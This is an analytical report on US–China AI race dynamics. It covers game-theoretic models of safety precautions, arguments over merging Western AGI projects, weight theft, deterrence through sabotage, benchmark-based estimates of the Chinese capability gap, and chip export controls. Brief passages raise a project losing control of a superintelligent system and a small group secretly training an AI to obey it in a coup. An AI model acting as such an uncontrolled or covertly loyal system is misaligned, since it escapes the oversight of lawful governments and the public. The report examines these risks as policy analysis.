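Enmity is the hardest to match. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the AI race between the United States and China will intensify as part of their wider rivalry, which suggests that enmity will rise. But enmity also depends on how bad a government thinks a disaster would be. It is the gap in value between the government's own victory and a rival's safe victory, divided by the gap between its own victory and a disaster. Suppose a government values its own victory at 100, a rival's safe victory at 90 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity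 is 10 / 100, or 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for a rival to choose complete safety. If the same government thinks a disaster would be much less harmful and values it at 80, its enmity is 10 / 20, or 0.5, although it dislikes its rival no more than before.

The model already accounts for the common objection that rivals fear accidents too, because no outcome in it is worse than a disaster. That fear makes the race safer only if decision-makers think a disaster would be much worse than losing and believe that precautions would prevent it. Forecasts of what Chinese and American leaders will say and do about catastrophic risk may therefore be as useful as forecasts of sanctions.

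### What changes with other assumptions

In the original model, even a tiny advantage in the final score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced this certainty with a probability. If k is a team's capability minus its safety level, team 1 wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time when m is 2, 73% when it is 10, and more than 99% when it is 50. As m grows, the leader's safety approaches lead divided by enmity. When m is very low, cutting corners gains so little that both teams choose complete safety.

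Decisiveness also affects whether secrecy helps. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. In less decisive races, openness was safer because it discouraged weak teams from gambling. They expect a race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and more decisive near the end. Sharing results could therefore reduce risk early in a race but increase it later.

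They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each team benefits less from its own care, and both take fewer precautions. This seems closer to AI, where companies in second and third place also train and release powerful models.

In a further extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, by analogy with research on military casualties. Races that include autocracies are then more dangerous in the model, partly because a democracy responds to a careless rival by reducing its own precautions. The model has no data on AI developers to support the assumed difference between regimes.

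The most surprising results come from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models a race that lasts many rounds and in which states learn as they go. Each state can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. There are three levels of knowledge, and deployment is perfectly safe at the highest. A state that deploys before reaching that level can choose the most powerful version of its technology or a weaker one that it understands better.

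Suppose two states are tied at the middle level. If both wait, each loses the race half the time, which lowers its expected utility by e / 2, where e is enmity. If one deploys the weaker version, there is a 10% chance that the race ends at once, including a 1% chance of a disaster, which lowers utility by 1. Deploying is worthwhile if 0.10 × e / 2 is greater than 0.01, so a state does it when enmity is above 0.2.

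A laggard will probably lose if it waits, but it can deploy only a version of its AI that it barely understands. Stafford and colleagues found that it waits if enmity is moderate or if its version has little chance of success. In either case, a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If enmity is high and its version is fairly good, the laggard deploys it anyway. The race then becomes safer once the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. This contradicts the simple formula, in which a narrower lead always means less safety. A forecast that China will close the gap therefore does not by itself show that the risk will rise.

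Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version when each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% would increase the total risk, because both states would stop waiting. This is less of a problem at high enmity, since states are more willing to deploy a dangerous version anyway.

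Safety research looks more helpful in the original model, *Racing to the Precipice*. If rivals shared research that halved the speed they lose for a given level of safety, the leader's safety would double from Δ / e to Δ / (0.5 × e). With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 1, it would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. The two models differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* are certain to build the system, while the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can decide to wait. Whether shared safety research helps therefore depends partly on whether developers would otherwise wait.

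Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose that the leader share some technical discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race for one dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

Other models change who suffers from carelessness. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk of disaster falls on the careless developer, which gives it a selfish reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a market of customers, which developers divide in proportion to their speed, but a careless developer may be found out and lose its revenue.

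Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival and so takes 60% of the market instead of 50%. If it has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing its whole share, its expected share falls to 48%. It would then do better by being careful, leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first. A government project without customers would not face this risk of losing market share.

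### Evidence from an experiment and from history

Nobody has measured the safety levels of real AI developers on the model's scale, so the formula has not been tested directly. The closest evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind made participants choose the unsafe option more often, and being ahead made them choose it less often.

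This fits the idea that being ahead lets a competitor put more effort into safety. But participants also became more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so, and their first-round choices predicted their later ones. The one-round model can't represent either effect. Both suggest that early habits and visible carelessness may matter as much as the size of the gap. The results come from exploratory analyses, which are weaker evidence than tests planned in advance, and participants have far less to lose than governments.

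Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical races, including the Cold War missile race. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately, and wrongly, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

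The atomic bomb gives more mixed evidence. American scientists published important results on nuclear fission at the start of the war, then began to conceal them around 1940 as a bomb came to seem possible. Fear of a German bomb helped push the project forward even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but he and his colleagues stayed uneasy until the first test. The project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, so rivalry cannot fully explain the risk-taking.

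Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, and some show how many weapons states built rather than how carefully. The forecasters in the conditional-trees study also saw little connection between an AI arms race and extinction, although their question was a poor test of rivalry between states.

### One project instead of several

A government could try to make the race safer by merging its country's developers. Under the formula, the effect might depend on which rival limits the leader's safety. If rivals have different levels of enmity, the leader's safety cannot exceed its lead over any rival divided by that rival's enmity, so the rival with the lowest ratio sets the limit.

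Suppose an American company leads another American company by 0.1 and a Chinese one by 0.4. If the American rival's enmity is 0.5 and the Chinese rival's is 0.8, dividing each lead by enmity gives safety limits of 0.2 and 0.5. The lower limit applies, so the leader's safety is 0.2. Merging the American companies removes that limit and raises safety to 0.5. But if China responds with its own merger, which cuts the lead to 0.15 and raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.15, lower than before the American merger. If the two American companies had hardly minded losing to each other, the Chinese rival would have set the limit from the start, and the American merger would not have raised safety.

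*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this trade-off in detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. A single project would have no other Western project to race against, though teams within it might still compete. It could also pool the West's computing power, which might increase the lead over China and leave more time for safety work later.

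A single project might also be better able to pause. Five companies can stop together only if they all agree or a law forces them to, while one project needs only one decision. Each additional project also adds another chance for something to go wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%.

Forethought thinks these benefits may be small. Regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, and competition sometimes improves safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible, and customers may prefer a safer product if they can recognise one. One careful company could find a safety method and share it with the rest. A government that had merged its developers to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even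 with a comfortable lead.

### Theft of model weights

Of the arguments for a merger, the one about theft depends most on the state. Whoever copies a model's weights gets the finished system without paying for the research or the training. With an enmity of 1, a theft that cut the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would also cut its safety from 0.3 to 0.1. Even before any theft, a developer that expected one could hurry because its lead might not last.

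Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, make the security case at length in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data-centre executives, and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Sources inside the companies had earlier told them that states were regularly stealing model weights and that some executives had rejected researchers' calls for better security.

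Most of those sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the claims about weights. The public cases that Harris and Harris list are reasons for concern, but none is a confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. A former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, and hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a key that gave them access to Microsoft customers' data.

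The economic argument for state involvement, which doesn't depend on the anonymous claims, is that a company alone bears the cost of delaying a product to improve security, while a theft also harms the rest of the country. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he suspected that the company understood the danger and expected only mild punishment for poor security, though he admitted this was a guess. A government can change these incentives, and it has counterintelligence agencies that companies lack.

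This still doesn't show that a government has to own or merge the companies. Forethought suggests that the government could instead provide security to several projects or require them to meet a high security standard. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it would also be a more attractive target. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings for a spy to exploit than the separate companies had. Forethought expects that a merger would make theft more difficult but also lead China to try harder, and it can't tell which effect would be larger. It is more confident that a merger would keep model weights away from less capable thieves.

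State control would not remove every weakness either. Harris and Harris found that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and that replacing those suppliers would take years. Despite military security, important information leaked to the Soviet Union from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Security measures such as isolating computers and closely monitoring staff might also drive away researchers a state project needs.

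### A sharper race between states

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for a national race to superintelligence are also reasons not to start one. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 2024, a US congressional commission's report made a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

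Supporters of a race to build superintelligence assume that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. If China could steal the results, the United States would gain no lead. Better security could prevent theft but make an attack more likely, because sabotage or war might then look like China's only option.

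They also think that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve very quickly, since slow progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. But fast progress would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If the project lost control of a system stronger than the world's armies, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its enemies.

Katzke and Futerman call an AI race between two states a trust dilemma. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too, because it gets 10 instead of 2. Many people instead describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

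With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will hold back too. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 50%. If it is 11, racing is always better and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A government that trusts its engineers to control superintelligence, and doubts that China would attack, may well value racing alone at more than 10, the payoff when both states hold back.

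Their own numerical example shows how difficult restraint could be. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it compares only these numbers, it will go ahead. It would hold back if inspections or other checks could reduce the 20% to less than 10%.

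The argument also applies only to a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance. A merger meant to improve security or enforce testing might alarm China less, if Chinese officials believed that was its purpose. Under the race formula, American talk of permanent military superiority is dangerous because it raises the laggard's enmity.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same fear of a rival's dominance but expects states to deter each other. States could use cyberattacks and other sabotage to stop a project that threatened them, so each would have a reason not to start one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say this situation may soon exist and that they are not calling for attacks. On this view, a merged national project that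 aimed for a strategic monopoly would invite sabotage, and gathering its equipment in fewer places could make it easier to attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence itself risks military escalation. A government would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's project had become threatening enough to sabotage, and a mistake could start the conflict that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

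### Concentrated power and less outside scrutiny

Forethought guesses, with little confidence, that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The single project would have the best AI systems in the West, no competitor with similar expertise, and close ties to the government. People outside it would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best systems to stay ahead.

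Central control could make a coup easier. A small group might secretly train an AI system to obey it instead of the lawful government, and fewer independent experts would be able to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme possibility. If AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about democracy, arguing that a system giving the United States power over every other country would also give the people who ran it power over other Americans.

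Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. Rival companies, customers and outside researchers can now test many commercial models, and a company that hides a fault may lose business when someone exposes it. A classified project would depend on government-chosen inspectors, and staff who disagreed with their managers could not leave for a Western competitor. Military secrecy might protect the model weights but also keep evidence that a system is dangerous from people who could recognise it.

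Supporters of a single project can design it to limit these problems. Forethought describes a project that would do only the first, most expensive stage of training and test the resulting models for safety. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell access to them. This would restore some competition, but a government could later cancel the arrangement, whereas separate companies have to compete. In a later series, Forethought compared projects led by one government or by companies with projects led by the United Nations or a coalition of countries, where no government would have sole control.

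### Faster or slower progress

People who favor a merger to gain time expect faster progress at first and slower progress later. Pooling computing power should help the project reach human-level AI sooner, and a larger lead would then allow it to pause. If the project reached that stage a year earlier but paused there for two years, more powerful systems would still arrive a year later than otherwise. Harris and Harris emphasize speed more throughout, though they want the project to consider the limits of its control methods when deciding what to build.

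Forethought is unsure whether the US would speed up. Bureaucracy could slow the project, fewer independent teams might produce fewer ideas, and China might respond with sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought is more confident that China would speed up its own work. Katzke and Futerman expect that a race would push both countries to develop superintelligence faster, and that an agreement each could verify would slow them down. The kind of deterrence Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would also slow both countries if it worked.

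China's response is therefore central to the arguments about both pace and safety. Forecasters could address it with two conditional questions: would China merge its leading AI projects within two years if the United States merged its own, and would it do so if the United States did not?

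## The gap between American and Chinese AI, and the chips behind it

In the race model, a leader with a small lead takes fewer precautions, so forecasters want to know how far ahead of Chinese developers American ones are. The lead is usually measured in months, and estimates vary a lot with the method. DeepSeek's own test results put V4 Pro, released in April 2026, about two months behind the best American models, while tests by a US government centre put the gap at about eight.

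### Turning scores into months

The simplest method takes the score of the best Chinese model, finds the date on which an American model first scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. Epoch AI publishes scores and dates that allow anyone to do this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which came out on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 was the first American model to do better, with 146.8. The table shows how the gap changes with the choice of American reference point:

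| American reference point | Date | Gap to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o3 | 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| First version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous record holder, with 144.0 | 25 March 2025 | 4.0 months |
| OpenAI's first announcement of o3 | 20 December 2024 | 7.1 months |

The first two rows differ because models appear weeks or months apart and almost never have identical scores. Counting from o3 understates the gap, since o3 was slightly better than Qwen3, and counting from Gemini overstates it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

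The last row shows the effect of release delays. OpenAI had a working version of o3 almost four months before customers could use it, although the company may have improved it in the meantime. Chinese companies also finish models before they release them. The gap between released models can therefore differ from the gap between the companies' best internal systems. The internal gap matters more in a race, but outsiders can't measure it.

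The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3 is 141.9 to 148.4. If the true score was at the bottom, OpenAI's o1 had already beaten it in December 2024, and the gap was more than seven months. If it was at the top, Qwen3 was ahead of Grok 4, which xAI had released only two weeks earlier. The average gap across many models is much more reliable than the gap for any one of them.

A gap also widens when the trailing country stops improving. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four strong models between July and December 2025, all scoring between 144.6 and 145.3. Over the same period, American scores rose from 147.4 for Grok 4 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December, o3 was seven and a half months old. Anyone using the same method in July and in December would have reported that the gap had more than doubled.

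### Measurements of named Chinese models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American models on Epoch AI's index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests individual Chinese models. It uses a method from the design of school exams, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If θ is a model's capability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model solves the task with probability

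p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer estimates every θ and δ at once from the record of which models solved which tasks, which makes it possible to compare models that took partly different tests. CAISI then rescales the results so that every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) puts China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

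CAISI converted points into months by fitting trend lines to the best models of each country, and concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own report had compared it with much newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Both conclusions are understandable when one looks at separate tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
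|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 matches Opus 4.6 on the first two tests but is far behind on the other three. Developers may train on material that resembles well-known public tests, and they can choose which results to publish. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of the three on which DeepSeek did badly were not public. But those three also measure different skills from the first two, so some of the difference may come from a real weakness in long practical tasks rather than from training on material that resembles the public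 tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap two months later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On cyber tasks alone, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had claimed its model was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics tests, and without them the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

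CAISI belongs to the same department that writes the export controls on chips, so confirmation from elsewhere is valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has provided some for cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

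AISI ran two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could manage to those that require an expert, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched models that were four months older, and DeepSeek V4 matched one that was five months older. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, which was already seven months old and had never been the best at cyber tasks. DeepSeek V4's gap on this test was therefore more than seven months, larger than the headline range suggests. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

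| Chinese model | Tester and subject | Closest American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four fields | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, network attack | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

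Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test with 41 software vulnerabilities, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The two institutes didn't convert these results into a gap in months.

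### Gaps in percentages

Some well-publicised reports describe a much narrower gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026 as concluding that the gap had "effectively closed". The Index also concluded that models from the two countries had repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 3% on LiveBench, a public collection of tests, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for an Anthropic model.

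A percentage like this is hard to interpret because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. If LiveBench's maximum is 100, DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so DeepSeek's missed 14% more. Models can also be 3% apart on an easy test and much further apart on a hard one, as CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 show. DeepSeek's model ranked only sixth on LiveBench, where three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

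Leaderboard positions also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis ranking in July to ninth by September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI released new models. A forecaster who used the July ranking as a base rate would probably have overestimated China's chance of taking first place.

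### The lag of open models

Both models in AISI's study are Chinese, but the study measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, not how far Chinese models trail American ones. In 2025, Alibaba sold access to Qwen3-Max without publishing its weights, so the model counted towards the Chinese lag but not the open-model lag. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the reverse, an American model with open weights.

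Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points would normally correspond to about seven months. The gap in months can be smaller than that because the release of a much better closed model widens the gap in points immediately, while the gap in months grows only one day at a time.

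In 2026, the best open models came from Chinese companies, so the open-model lag and the Chinese lag were often similar. That could change quickly if Moonshot and Z.ai stopped publishing their weights, because the open-model lag would grow without any change in what Chinese developers could build.

The open-model lag is the more useful figure for people who defend computer networks. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a model after downloading it, so the lag is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use today's best abilities without restrictions. AISI warned that its result might not hold for the next jump in ability, because two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had improved unusually fast. For questions about a race between countries, the right figure is the lag of Chinese models, including any closed ones.

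### What the export controls forbid

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it changed the performance limits that decide which chips need a licence and extended the licence requirement to controlled chips sold anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in restricted countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused licences for China.

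The main exception is Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip from the generation before Blackwell. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has judged applications to export it to China case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The exporter has to show that American customers can still get enough chips, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment, and the buyer has to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, from the vendor site Introl, also reports a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. By November, Washington had allowed only limited shipments under this policy. A forecasting question about whether the United States "allows" H200 sales would therefore reveal little about Chinese computing power unless it also covered how many chips arrived.

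Chinese companies could also get around the controls by using chips abroad, possibly through subsidiaries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may then have bought Blackwell chips without licences. BIS (2026) responded with guidance that such companies still needed licences under the older rules, wherever they were.

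Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on chips in a Southeast Asian data centre. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. This matters for forecasts of a Chinese national project like the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario, because the Chinese government could not requisition chips that its companies were renting in Malaysia.

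BIS restricted the rental of computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses controlled American chips to give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count together towards that limit, and the rule can apply to chips installed years ago. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

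The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need about five months to do the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. They would need more than 50 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations in Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for experiments and fairly small models, but not for the largest training runs.

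How much computing power Chinese companies will lose is still uncertain. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS will review their requests individually, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If BIS approves most of the requests, the rule will affect Chinese companies much less than its text suggests.

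### From fewer chips to later models

A training run needs a certain number of operations, so a developer with fewer chips has to run them for longer or train a smaller model. China may be renting a quarter of its computing power abroad. If it lost all of that, a training run using everything left would take about 33% longer (1 / 0.75 = 1.33) than one using the original total. If it lost a third of the total, the run would take 50% longer.

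The loss would be very uneven. Moonshot trains mostly on rented chips abroad, and a person who knows its operations told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to at least 12 if it lost all of them. That is consistent with losing about half its computing power. Its next major model, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

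Longer intervals between a developer's releases increase its average gap, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a developer is six months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its gap grows to 12 months just before the next release and averages nine. If it releases one every 12 months, the gap grows to 18 months and averages 12. The effect on the national gap would be smaller, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

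A company can also make do with a smaller model. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), in November 2026. Instead, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. With the same amount of training data and the same share of parameters in use, a model four times as large needs roughly four times the computing power. Z.ai claims that a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

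Chinese chips could eventually replace the lost American ones. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can run reliably for as long as a large model requires. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the real test will be the quality of Chinese models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Metaculus' conditional question about a Chinese frontier model is slightly less strict, since a model trained mainly on Chinese chips would count. The 71% forecast on that question was made before the new rule, which gives companies a stronger reason to switch to Chinese chips but does not improve Huawei's chips.

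### Have the controls widened the gap?

Recent delays are the best evidence that the controls are working. Z.ai missed its release date for GLM-5.5, and one of Reuters' sources said the new rule could delay it into 2027. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months, which would still be within the range Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025.

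Most measurements, however, suggest that the gap is shrinking. AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had shrunk since 2025, and CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2. Chinese developers have also done well with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen3, about a hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. Qwen3 scored two points lower, which is less than two months of progress at 14 points a year. Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's figures, credits researchers' skill at adapting models to the hardware they have. He thinks this could weaken the effect of American restrictions.

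These measurements don't show the effect of the November rule, because the companies trained those models before it existed. They may also be a poor test of the earlier controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American companies are not allowed to export to China. If he is right, China narrowed the gap in 2026 partly by using chips that the controls were meant to block.

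Another difficulty is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. American companies have since become better at blocking it, and Reuters' sources blamed this for part of the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot. According to Chan, the blocking affects the later stages of training, so it slows updates to existing models first. Limits on computing power mainly affect the long initial training runs for new flagship models.

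Distillation also makes a small gap harder to interpret. A developer that learns from a rival's answers can follow closely without being able to take the lead, because once ahead it would have no one to copy. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, a four-month lag doesn't mean they could take the lead four months after American companies stopped developing new models.

Nobody can observe how large the gap would have been without the controls, but comparing companies could help forecasters estimate the controls' effect. Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. If the November rule matters, their releases in 2027 should slow down more than DeepSeek's. If all of them slow down equally, better defences against distillation would be a more likely explanation. Asking about the release dates of both Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5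 would therefore be more informative than asking about either alone.

The controls could also have opposite effects in the short and long run. Chan expects the loss of foreign chips to make China's industry less vulnerable to such restrictions in the long run, and Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia also stood to lose sales, but its argument has some merit for forecasts of 2035 rather than 2027, because Chinese chipmakers now have customers who can't easily buy from anyone else.

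### A war over Taiwan

American export controls slow Chinese developers, but a war over Taiwan would slow nearly all AI developers, because the leading American developers and the Chinese companies that rent or import Nvidia chips depend on TSMC's factories there. An invasion or blockade could stop deliveries to all of them at once, and replacement factories elsewhere would take years to build.

Progress would continue, since existing data centres outside the war zone could keep running and researchers could find better methods. But developers plan on having many more chips each year. A company that expected to double its stock every year would have half as many chips as planned after one year without deliveries, and a quarter as many after two. If the computation needed for its planned training runs also doubled every year, those runs would take twice as long as planned after one year and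 four times as long after two.

The effect on the American lead is harder to predict. American developers would keep their larger stock of chips but lose the growth they had planned on. Chinese developers would lose access to new Nvidia chips and probably to rented ones, but Huawei might keep supplying them if its own factories and imports survived the war. The gap could therefore narrow while progress slowed in both countries. In the race model, a narrower gap and the added enmity from a war would be a dangerous combination, but slower progress would leave more time for safety research.

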